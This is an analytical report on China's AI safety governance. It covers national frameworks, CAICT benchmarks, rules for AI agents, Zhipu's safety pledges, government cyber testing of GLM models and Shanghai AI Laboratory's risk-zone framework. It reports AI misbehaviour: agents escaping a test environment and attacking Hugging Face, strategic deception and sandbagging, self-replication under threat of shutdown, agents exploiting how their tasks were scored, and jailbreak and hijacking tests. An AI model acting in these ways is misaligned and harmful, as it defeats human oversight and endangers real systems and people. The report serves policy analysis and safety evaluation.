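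The framework also covers far more than severe risks. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, lists ideological security, damage to cultural diversity and other countries' export controls among the dangers in version 3.0. It argues that Americans worry about technology escaping people, whereas China worries about it escaping the order of the state and society. This contrast captures the breadth of the Chinese list but is a little too neat, because the article also acknowledges that version 3.0 includes the catastrophic risks discussed in the United States.

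Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that regulators could still use it as a standard when supervising companies, and that companies might follow it to gain users' trust. His interviewer pointed out that version 3.0 also set red lines for downloading and using open-source models, according to the transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen replied that requirements should be strict in proportion to the risk.

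In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), officials described a testing system in which companies would assess themselves, outside organisations would check the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. One CAC official conceded that regular professional testing was still lacking in several areas, including poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

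### Leaders' statements and plans for standards

China's top leaders began mentioning AI safety more often in early 2025. In January, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to driving on a motorway, where drivers need reliable brakes before they accelerate. According to Concordia AI, he was arguing that safety and development do not conflict.

On 28 February the Politburo held a study session on making China safer. Xi Jinping, China's leader, presented AI safety as part of national security, and the session placed AI risks under public security alongside natural disasters, industrial accidents, and food and drug safety. Three days earlier the government had added AI to the risks that officials must monitor under its national emergency plan. Concordia AI saw a steady move towards more concrete measures, though it noted that detailed measures on frontier safety had yet to appear. These statements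 don't show that the leaders had severe risks in mind, because the public security category could also cover deepfake fraud.

Xi was more specific in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. His wording was close to that of the 2021 ethical norms. The following month, a senior diplomat told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

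Some Chinese experts reject the idea of building first and regulating later. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that AI's risks are too systemic for this approach. Concordia AI reported in 2025 that he wants a law that would let the central government suspend the development or deployment of dangerous systems. His proposal suggests that the government has no clear legal power to do this now. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. In April 2026, two articles in state media opposed one on the grounds that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

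Technical standards may arrive sooner. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan covering 24 current and future standards, including a proposed guide to safeguards against loss of control. In March 2026 it set up an AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen, replacing one that had also handled subjects such as quantum computing. The new group's vice-chairs come from CAICT and several cybersecurity and police bodies, so it has closer links to the state than the network of advisers behind CnAISDA.

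TC260's first priorities for 2026 included agent safety and safeguards, data protection, and emotional chatbots, but not the misuse of AI for biological or chemical weapons. Concordia AI expected the new group to speed up standard-setting, but Concordia has since joined the group and may be inclined to view it favourably.

### What CAICT tested and what it kept anonymous

CAICT is among China's most active testers of AI models. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, already included questions on whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. But during 2025, CAICT published results only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. All 15 models it tested for hallucinations produced them more than 10% of the time.

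The coding tests are more relevant to severe risks. In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 open models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek). Testers without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable.

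CAICT did not publish each model's rating. Only four of the 15 models scored better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk. The totals are not enough to draw a similar conclusion about Zhipu or DeepSeek. Withholding the names may make companies more willing to take part, but it prevents users from choosing a safer model and outsiders from checking whether a developer has improved.

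CAICT did name the model in at least one other test, conducted with the financial technology company Ant Group. It found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of content risk. The same report described an unnamed Chinese reasoning model whose harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it.

CAICT's report of November 2025 also ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Leaks of personal data from chatbots were a medium priority because they were likely but less severe. Loss of control to AGI ranked medium-to-low because, although the harm would be extreme, it was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had previously stressed them. The report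 observed that foreign tests focus more on frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values.

Even so, CAICT released its Safety Benchmark 2.0 less than three months later, in February 2026, with a new category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. It had apparently decided that these risks were worth testing even if they were not urgent. Results have come more slowly. The first published tests of 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices and showed that many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year included only some of the new categories, and Concordia AI could not tell when the rest would follow.

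### Rules for AI agents

AI agents brought concerns about control into everyday regulation. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent act on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database. In March the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the program leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a guide to using it safely, titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual".

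TC260 followed with a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. The report identified 11 security threats and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats were practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against more serious failures.

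On 8 May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued a national policy on agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and calls on developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and on users to keep the final decision. News reports described these as requirements. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal analysis for companies on Mondaq, classes the text as a policy document and treats it mainly as a sign of where regulation is heading. The consequences for a company that ignored the policy are therefore less clear than for one that launched an unregistered chatbot.

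Version 3.0 of the Governance Framework goes into more practical detail. An appendix advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, to have a person approve high-risk actions, and to cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it. OhmyNews compares this to the way an employer hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued a binding rule on research itself. It requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before work begins. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. These reviews could in principle stop a dangerous project before anyone trains a model, which registration cannot do, but their effect will depend on standards for the reviewers that CAICT and another institute have yet to write. A binding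 regulation on AI companions, issued the same month, is mostly about protecting children and other vulnerable users.

China has begun drafting its strictest measure for agents, a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA it would be the first of its kind in the world. Officials seem to have the more serious failures in mind. On 1 September, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, the senior CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass their test environments and attack real systems. When a draft of the standard appears, the most important question will be whether it requires developers to test for this behaviour before release.

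### The reaction to American calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of frontier AI. Chinese state media attacked the idea. The Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold back China's AI industry. China Daily called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and objected that a global safety framework could not exclude China.

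Despite this hostility, official bodies and state media still acknowledged the risks. TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on the same day as China Daily's editorial, and two days later the newspaper ran a discussion of it, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". The next day he called for prompt action to stop AI from "getting out of control" and cited the new framework, as reported in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

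The editorials were therefore mainly about who would set the rules and whom they would constrain. China's suspicion had some basis, since some participants in the American debate had argued that Chinese progress was a security threat. China's state security minister had similarly warned that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure.

Still, the editorials gave Chinese developers no reason to think their government wanted them to slow down. Since early 2026 Beijing has pushed to bring AI into every industry as a new source of economic growth. It relies on standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic suggested. CNA's one example of Chinese officials holding back AI products until their rules were ready is the chatbot delay of 2023, when the rules concerned content.

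## Zhipu and the joint company pledges of 2024

No binding Chinese rule appears to require dangerous-capability tests, so a company that runs them does so by choice. In May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to promise such tests, and sixteen others made a similar but weaker promise that December.

### From a university group to a listed company

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. According to the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026), the company grew out of the university's Knowledge Engineering Group. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* reports that its founder Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, had state backing and wanted AI to serve national strategic purposes. Zhipu released its first GLM model in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT came out and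 three years before Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the scientists' red lines.

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It was the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Investors valued Zhipu at about $7 billion when it listed and about $65 billion by mid-July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

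In a memo that July, Tang told staff that for the next two years the company would work on long tasks, autonomous agents and models that train themselves, rather than chase short-term income from applications. He also argued that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not technological barriers. The self-training models in his plan are close to what TC260 warned about two months later.

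### What the two pledges ask of companies

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached several Chinese companies beforehand, but only Zhipu was among the 16 signatories. At least one more Chinese company must have joined later, because AI Frontiers referred in October 2025 to Chinese "companies" that had signed.

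CAICT announced the Chinese commitments in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that takes guidance from the industry ministry, had organised them. Zhipu signed these too, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and 11 other companies.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming to find severe threats | Red-teaming to find severe threats |
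| Transparency | Tell governments and the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks | Much the same |
| Organisation | Internal structures responsible for safety | Internal structures, including a safety team |
| Thresholds | Set red lines for severe risks and publish them in a safety framework | None |
| Duty to stop | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | None |
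| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | A fuller set of security requirements |
| Open-source releases | No specific commitment | Take appropriate safety measures |

Singer found that the Seoul and Chinese pledges sometimes use identical language on testing, transparency and organisation. They differ on what happens after a test. A Seoul signatory has to decide in advance how much risk is too much and what it will do if a model reaches that level. A company that signed only the Chinese pledge could find that its model gave substantial help with a cyberattack, disclose this, and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any of the pledge's six commitments.

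Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy and businesses still remembered its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence from the drafting. The Chinese text is stronger on open weights, which the Seoul text does not mention. This matters a great deal for these companies because most of them release open weights.

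Neither pledge is legally binding, but AIIA's earlier promises have sometimes turned into law. Singer says the recommendations and industry pledge its working groups drew up in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He thought the 2024 commitments might also become law, though there is little sign of that yet.

### What the reissue of July 2025 added

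AIIA's commitments came out again in July 2025, in a session that CnAISDA hosted at the World AI Conference. Concordia AI compared the two versions and found that the first five commitments, on safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency, had not changed.

The sixth commitment originally covered research on frontier safety and named two technologies, agents and embodied AI (AI systems with a physical body, such as robots). The new version added promises to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, but it no longer named the two technologies and did not define the frontier risks. A new seventh commitment covered international dialogue and the exchange of good practice.

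Five more companies signed the reissued pledge, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. None of the five is known mainly for building frontier models, so the reissue increased the number of signatories more than it expanded coverage of the field.

Accounts differ on who backed the new text. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round, while Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original 17. A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers article called it misleading, saying the second round was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed. If the reader is right, we can't infer DeepSeek's attitude from its absence.

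CAICT also published 43 practices, which it had been collecting since March, that companies said they were using to carry out the commitments. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail on what any individual company did, so an outsider could not use them to check whether Zhipu or any other company had tested a given model for a severe risk.

### Convergence, or a shared vocabulary

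Singer saw the December pledge as a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers. He pointed to the similar wording and to a habit in Chinese diplomacy of launching a domestic version of an international idea shortly before accepting the idea itself. China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. He saw the pledge as a step towards accepting the Seoul text, and hoped more Chinese companies would sign it at the Paris summit in February 2025.

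The China Media Project thinks this likeness is overstated. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the national standard on generative AI, which emphasises political content. That standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew in December what the regulator meant by a safe model. The standard also requires red-teaming, but there the term refers to its question-bank tests. The China Media Project noted that Zhipu often sends people to international meetings on AI safety, yet its GLM-4.5 model denied that Taiwan had ever gone through democratisation.

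Neither argument is conclusive. The similar wording strongly suggests that the Chinese drafters had read the Seoul text, but it is weak evidence that the signatories intended to test for biological or cyber risks. The companies' work on the content standard shows that they understood the political meaning of *anquan*, but they may have had other meanings in mind too, since a company can test for both content and these risks.

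The signatories' later conduct is a better guide, and it mostly supports the China Media Project's caution. SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results from nine leading Chinese companies, including Zhipu, and found that only nine of their 857 models had results available at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Some of the 857 models came out before either pledge, and companies may have tested others privately. But both pledges promised transparency, so private tests alone would not fulfil them.

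### Whether Zhipu published a safety framework

The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu seems to have missed the deadline, since AI Frontiers in October 2025 and Labenz in July 2026 both described the Chinese signatories' promises as unfulfilled.

One source, the Future of Life Institute, disagrees. Its comparison from late 2025 lists Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress, and describes OpenAI's the same way.

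The entry gives no title for Zhipu's document. The institute based at least some of its judgements about implementation on companies' survey answers, so Zhipu may have told it about a framework that outsiders could not read. One of the developers Colville met in 2026 described an internal framework like this, though not necessarily at Zhipu. That explanation is a guess, and a simpler one is that one of the sources made a mistake. Zhipu probably had no public framework in either December 2025 or the summer of 2026. The Seoul pledge called for a published framework because outsiders can't hold a company to thresholds they haven't seen.

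### What government testers found in GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. CAISI published its assessment the following month. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers without adding any filter, as a user with enough hardware could. Zhipu's own service might have given different results, especially on refusals.

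CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Overall it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but its cyber skills were closer to the frontier, at about the level of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

Two tests measured those skills directly. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

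| Model | ExploitBench score (%) | CTF-Archive puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI ran the three American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. The public versions of these models would therefore have given an attacker less help than the scores suggest.

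The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result in separate tests. It found GLM-5.2 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, four to seven months behind the best closed models. Earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months. AISI's result supports CAISI's findings, which readers might otherwise discount because CAISI belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival.

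CAISI then tested whether the model would refuse to help with 30 cyber requests that had a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks to carry out as an agent, over as many as 300 turns each. These tasks involved building working attacks but did not mention any malicious purpose, and the model never refused. It had apparently learned to recognise bad intentions more than dangerous work, and attackers don't need to state their intentions.

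GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether its answers were correct, so the results don't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its own users. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or calendar entry, and none of them worked. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against new attacks that CAISI designed for it, though not as long as the American models.

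These comparisons partly reflect how the companies release their models. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with filters on, because the public can only use them that way, and GLM-5.2's without a filter, because anyone can run it without one. Users can also remove an open model's refusals, so CAISI regarded its results as a lower bound on possible misuse.

In Seoul in 2024, Zhipu promised to test for severe threats and be open about what it found. Two years later, it released GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model then available, without reporting any results on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

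Open release did help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents, after American models had declined to help. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, finds this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says that companies should not release dangerous capabilities openly because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He notes that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. The Hugging Face case doesn't settle the argument, since a technology company with its own AI specialists can defend itself far better than a hospital can.

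### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu planned to test and strengthen its controls in the meantime, with help from selected security partners. Other customers could pay to use the model through Zhipu's service.

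This time Zhipu published cyber results at launch. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the figures from the company's documentation. The score on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, rose from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 to 84.5 for GLM-5.3. The score on ExploitBench more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4. Zhipu ran these tests itself, but CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench, so the company's method does not seem to inflate its scores by much.

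The rise was only partly intentional. Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, but the model's ability to turn those flaws into attacks grew faster than the company expected, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Zhipu thus discovered a dangerous capability after training, which is what thresholds set in advance are meant to deal with.

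*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing weights. The article also lists the protections Zhipu had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's activity and training it to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training stays with the model after someone downloads it.

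Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August under a new licence that allows users to alter the model and sell products based on it. A company needs a security review only if its annual revenue exceeds $10 billion and it wants to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This clause affects the largest cloud companies but not small criminal groups, which would be unlikely to comply with the licence anyway.

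Later tests suggest that the extra two weeks did not make the downloadable model much safer. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

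Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model, and that fairly simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and argues for restricting such models, so its figures deserve some caution. But Irregular's finding on refusals agrees with Anthropic's findings and matches what CAISI had seen in GLM-5.2.

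### Where Zhipu stands on the four steps

| Step | What Zhipu had done by early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sign a pledge | Signed in Seoul in May 2024 and in China that December |
| Publish test results for a named model | Published cyber results for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, but no set of tests covering all the main severe risks |
| Publish a safety framework | Probably not, although the Future of Life Institute lists one |
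| Change a release because of risk | Delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 |

Zhipu appears to have delayed a model's release before publishing a framework for such decisions. The delay was a real decision with some disadvantage to the company, which builds its following on open models, but it was short and ended in a full release. Without a published framework, nobody outside Zhipu knows what result would have made the company wait longer, or whether any result would have led it to withhold the weights permanently.

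## Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and tests

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the World AI Conference. It is the kind of safety framework that Zhipu promised in Seoul. Its co-author Concordia AI described it as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, and no leading Chinese company seems to have published one earlier. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published safety policies included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no Chinese company.

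### Why the laboratory went first

The laboratory was better placed than a company to write such a document. As a government-backed research institution, it would not lose chatbot customers by setting strict thresholds. By spring 2024 it also had researchers writing test questions about severe risks. That July, several Shanghai government bureaus set up an AI safety and governance laboratory with Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance arm, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, who now chairs TC260's AI safety working group, also proposed warning lines and red lines for AI that month.

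The framework also committed the laboratory to less than it would have committed a company. The laboratory presents it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, so it mostly concerns other organisations' decisions. A company that published the same text would be promising to hold back its own products, which probably explains part of the delay among companies.

### The AI-45° Law

The framework grew out of a principle that Zhou calls the AI-45° Law. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a graph that has capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. If both improve at the same rate, AI development follows a 45-degree line. Below the line, systems are more capable than they are safe.

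Yang and colleagues, including Zhou, think the whole field is well below the line, a condition they call "crippled AI". Developers build a model, discover its weaknesses and only then add protections. Red-teaming finds only some faults, and filters added at the end often make a model less useful. With the law, researchers at one of China's leading laboratories are therefore objecting directly to putting capability first. However, they describe the problem as worldwide, and their examples of rapid progress are OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4.

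Despite its name, the law is a recommendation, and it allows some distance from the line. Nobody can measure whether a laboratory is following it, because a 45-degree angle is meaningful only if both axes use comparable units, and researchers have no agreed unit for either capability or safety.

The yellow and red lines are more practical. Yang and colleagues put the red lines at the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. They took five red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which an AI system would cross by doing any of the following: copying or improving itself without permission, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or deceiving people. A yellow line gives warning before a system reaches one of these. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, while one above it needs much stricter checks. They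 intended the yellow line to extend policies such as Anthropic's.

Because the graph has two axes, a developer can move a model away from a red line by making it safer without making it less capable. This is less reassuring for open-weight models, because users can remove their refusals and keep all of their capability.

Yang and colleagues also proposed a research programme with three layers:

- **Approximate alignment:** developers train a model on examples of good answers and make it unlearn harmful material.
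- **Intervention:** people can inspect the model's reasoning and correct it while it works.
- **Reflection:** the model examines its own decisions, including what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

They also defined five levels of trustworthiness, from perceiving the world reliably to cooperating safely with other systems. They put Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models at the lowest level, and a preview of OpenAI's o1 one level higher because it checked safety policies during its reasoning.

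The laboratory turned some of this into projects, which Zhou announced alongside the framework in July 2025. One uses mathematical proof to check code that AI agents write. Another is SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model trained to consider safety as it works. At the same conference, Huo Fupeng, an official at China's main economic planning body, praised the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. This gave the idea official approval, but the government did not make it a rule.

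### From a threat to a zone

The framework sorts severe risks by where the danger comes from. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, its web page on the project, the laboratory lists four sources:

- Misuse, when people outside the developer's control exploit a model to cause harm.
- Loss of control, either because people gradually give up oversight or because a model actively undermines it.
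- Accidents, when a person or a model makes a mistake in a critical system such as a power grid.
- Systemic risks, when AI spreads through a society whose institutions are not ready for it.

Developers then examine seven narrower areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. These cover every source of danger except accidents.

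For each area, the assessors start with an outcome that they consider unacceptable, which is the red line. They then work out how it could happen by asking three questions. Where and how is the model available? Who or what is the threat? Which ability would the model need to contribute? The answers make up a concrete threat scenario, and this is the yellow line. Tests then place the model in one of three zones, as Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains:

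| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen its protections and control its deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough |

The red zone supplies the duty to stop that the Chinese companies left out of their 2024 pledge.

For biological weapons, the unacceptable outcome might be an attack that kills thousands of people. One route to it might involve a small group with some scientific training (the threat), a model that the group can download and run in private (the deployment), and the model's ability to explain why a laboratory procedure keeps failing (the capability). A model that made this scenario realistic would have crossed the yellow line, even if nobody had yet used it for an attack.

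The laboratory's first biology test asks a model to find the errors in a laboratory protocol, because this kind of help could remove a major obstacle for an inexperienced attacker. Another test measures how much the model knows about dangerous biology. It also measures one of the protections against misuse, which is whether the model refuses inappropriate requests for that knowledge.

In July 2025 the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. It said a firmer classification would require a more detailed study of the threats. A cautious developer would treat its model as yellow, strengthening the safeguards and limiting who could use it. But 13 of the 18 models already had open weights, so their developers could no longer limit who used them.

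### The tests of July 2025

The laboratory chose 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Six came from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The other ten came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. They ranged from small models that can run on a single computer to some of the most capable at the time.

It measured general ability as well as risk, in line with the 45-degree law. DeepSeek's R1 scored 86.7% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the same as OpenAI's o4-mini. On GAIA, a test of tasks that take several steps and often require tools, R1 scored 50.3% against o4-mini's 61.2%. At least one of the Chinese models was therefore capable enough that it was worth asking whether it posed severe risks.

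The table gives the results by area, with the changes that the laboratory made in its next report, in February 2026.

| Risk area | What the tests examined | Result in July 2025 | Change in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and complete attacks without human help | All green | 17 harder scenarios |
| Biology and chemistry | Dangerous knowledge, refusals and faulty protocols | Could not rule out yellow for most | No update |
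| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow | Newer models and a way to reduce the risk |
| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure and deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of small amounts of bad training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal from the developer's | All green | Agents that extend their own memory and tools |
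| Self-replication | Copying a complete working system to another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying under threat of shutdown |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone | No update |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory did not assign collusion to a zone because it thought the danger depended too much on the wider social system to be judged from a model's abilities alone.

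The green result for uncontrolled AI research came from a test for models that pretend to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. A model could pass this test and still be very good at AI research. The result therefore offers less reassurance than it seems to about systems that improve themselves beyond human control, which is the danger the phrase "uncontrolled AI research" suggests and the one TC260 later emphasised.

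Persuasion was the clearest warning, since most of the models were good enough at shifting opinions to fall in the yellow zone. The laboratory also found that newer models were gradually scoring worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. In these areas, development was moving away from the 45-degree line, on which safety and capability improve at the same pace.

### What changed in February 2026

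The laboratory published version 1.5 of its report on 15 February 2026. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for the update: models had become better at reasoning and coding, agents were spreading, and open models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models.

Version 1.5 tested 13 models, none of which had been in the first report. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. DeepSeek, which had two models in the first report, had none in the second. The wider range of Chinese companies makes version 1.5 more useful for judging the industry, but the complete change of models makes it a poor measure of any one company's progress.

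The summary of version 1.5 focuses on how failures happen and what developers can do about them. Unlike the first report's summary, it does not sort the models into zones.

The cyber tests put models in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) with the tools that professional hackers use. In the hacking puzzles, a model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Models that reasoned better generally did better. They solved easy and moderate puzzles quickly but consistently failed puzzles that required long planning or difficult reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). They also tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their mistakes.

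The laboratory tested models it had collected by the end of January, so these limits describe an earlier generation than the models causing concern that summer. For example, it tested Zhipu's GLM-4.7 rather than GLM-5.3.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could persuade other models, and found recent reasoning models much more persuasive than earlier ones. Training models to resist manipulation reduced shifts in their opinions by up to 62% without harming their general abilities.

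The findings on deception were more worrying. A model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects even if just 1% to 5% of the data used in further training was flawed. This is a particular problem for open models, because users can train them further on any data. Reducing the share of flawed data helped only slightly.

As they worked, some agents also learned to exploit the way their tasks were scored, or reused unsafe tools they had made or found. Telling agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection. But when the laboratory watched OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it did not find that contact with other agents made them less safe.

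The most surprising gap is the lack of new tests in biology and chemistry, because the first report had left its most important question about those fields unanswered and called for more detailed work.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI runs a separate platform that tracks risk more regularly and gives models a "risk index" in each of four areas. An early report from the platform, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, found that the highest index reached by any model had risen in a year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control.

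OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models were among the most capable in the world but kept low scores in all four areas, so the index does not measure capability alone. Safeguards seem to lower a model's score. In cyber offence, by contrast, the scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then declined. Chinese companies can therefore reduce their models' measured risk, whether or not they publish a policy for doing so.

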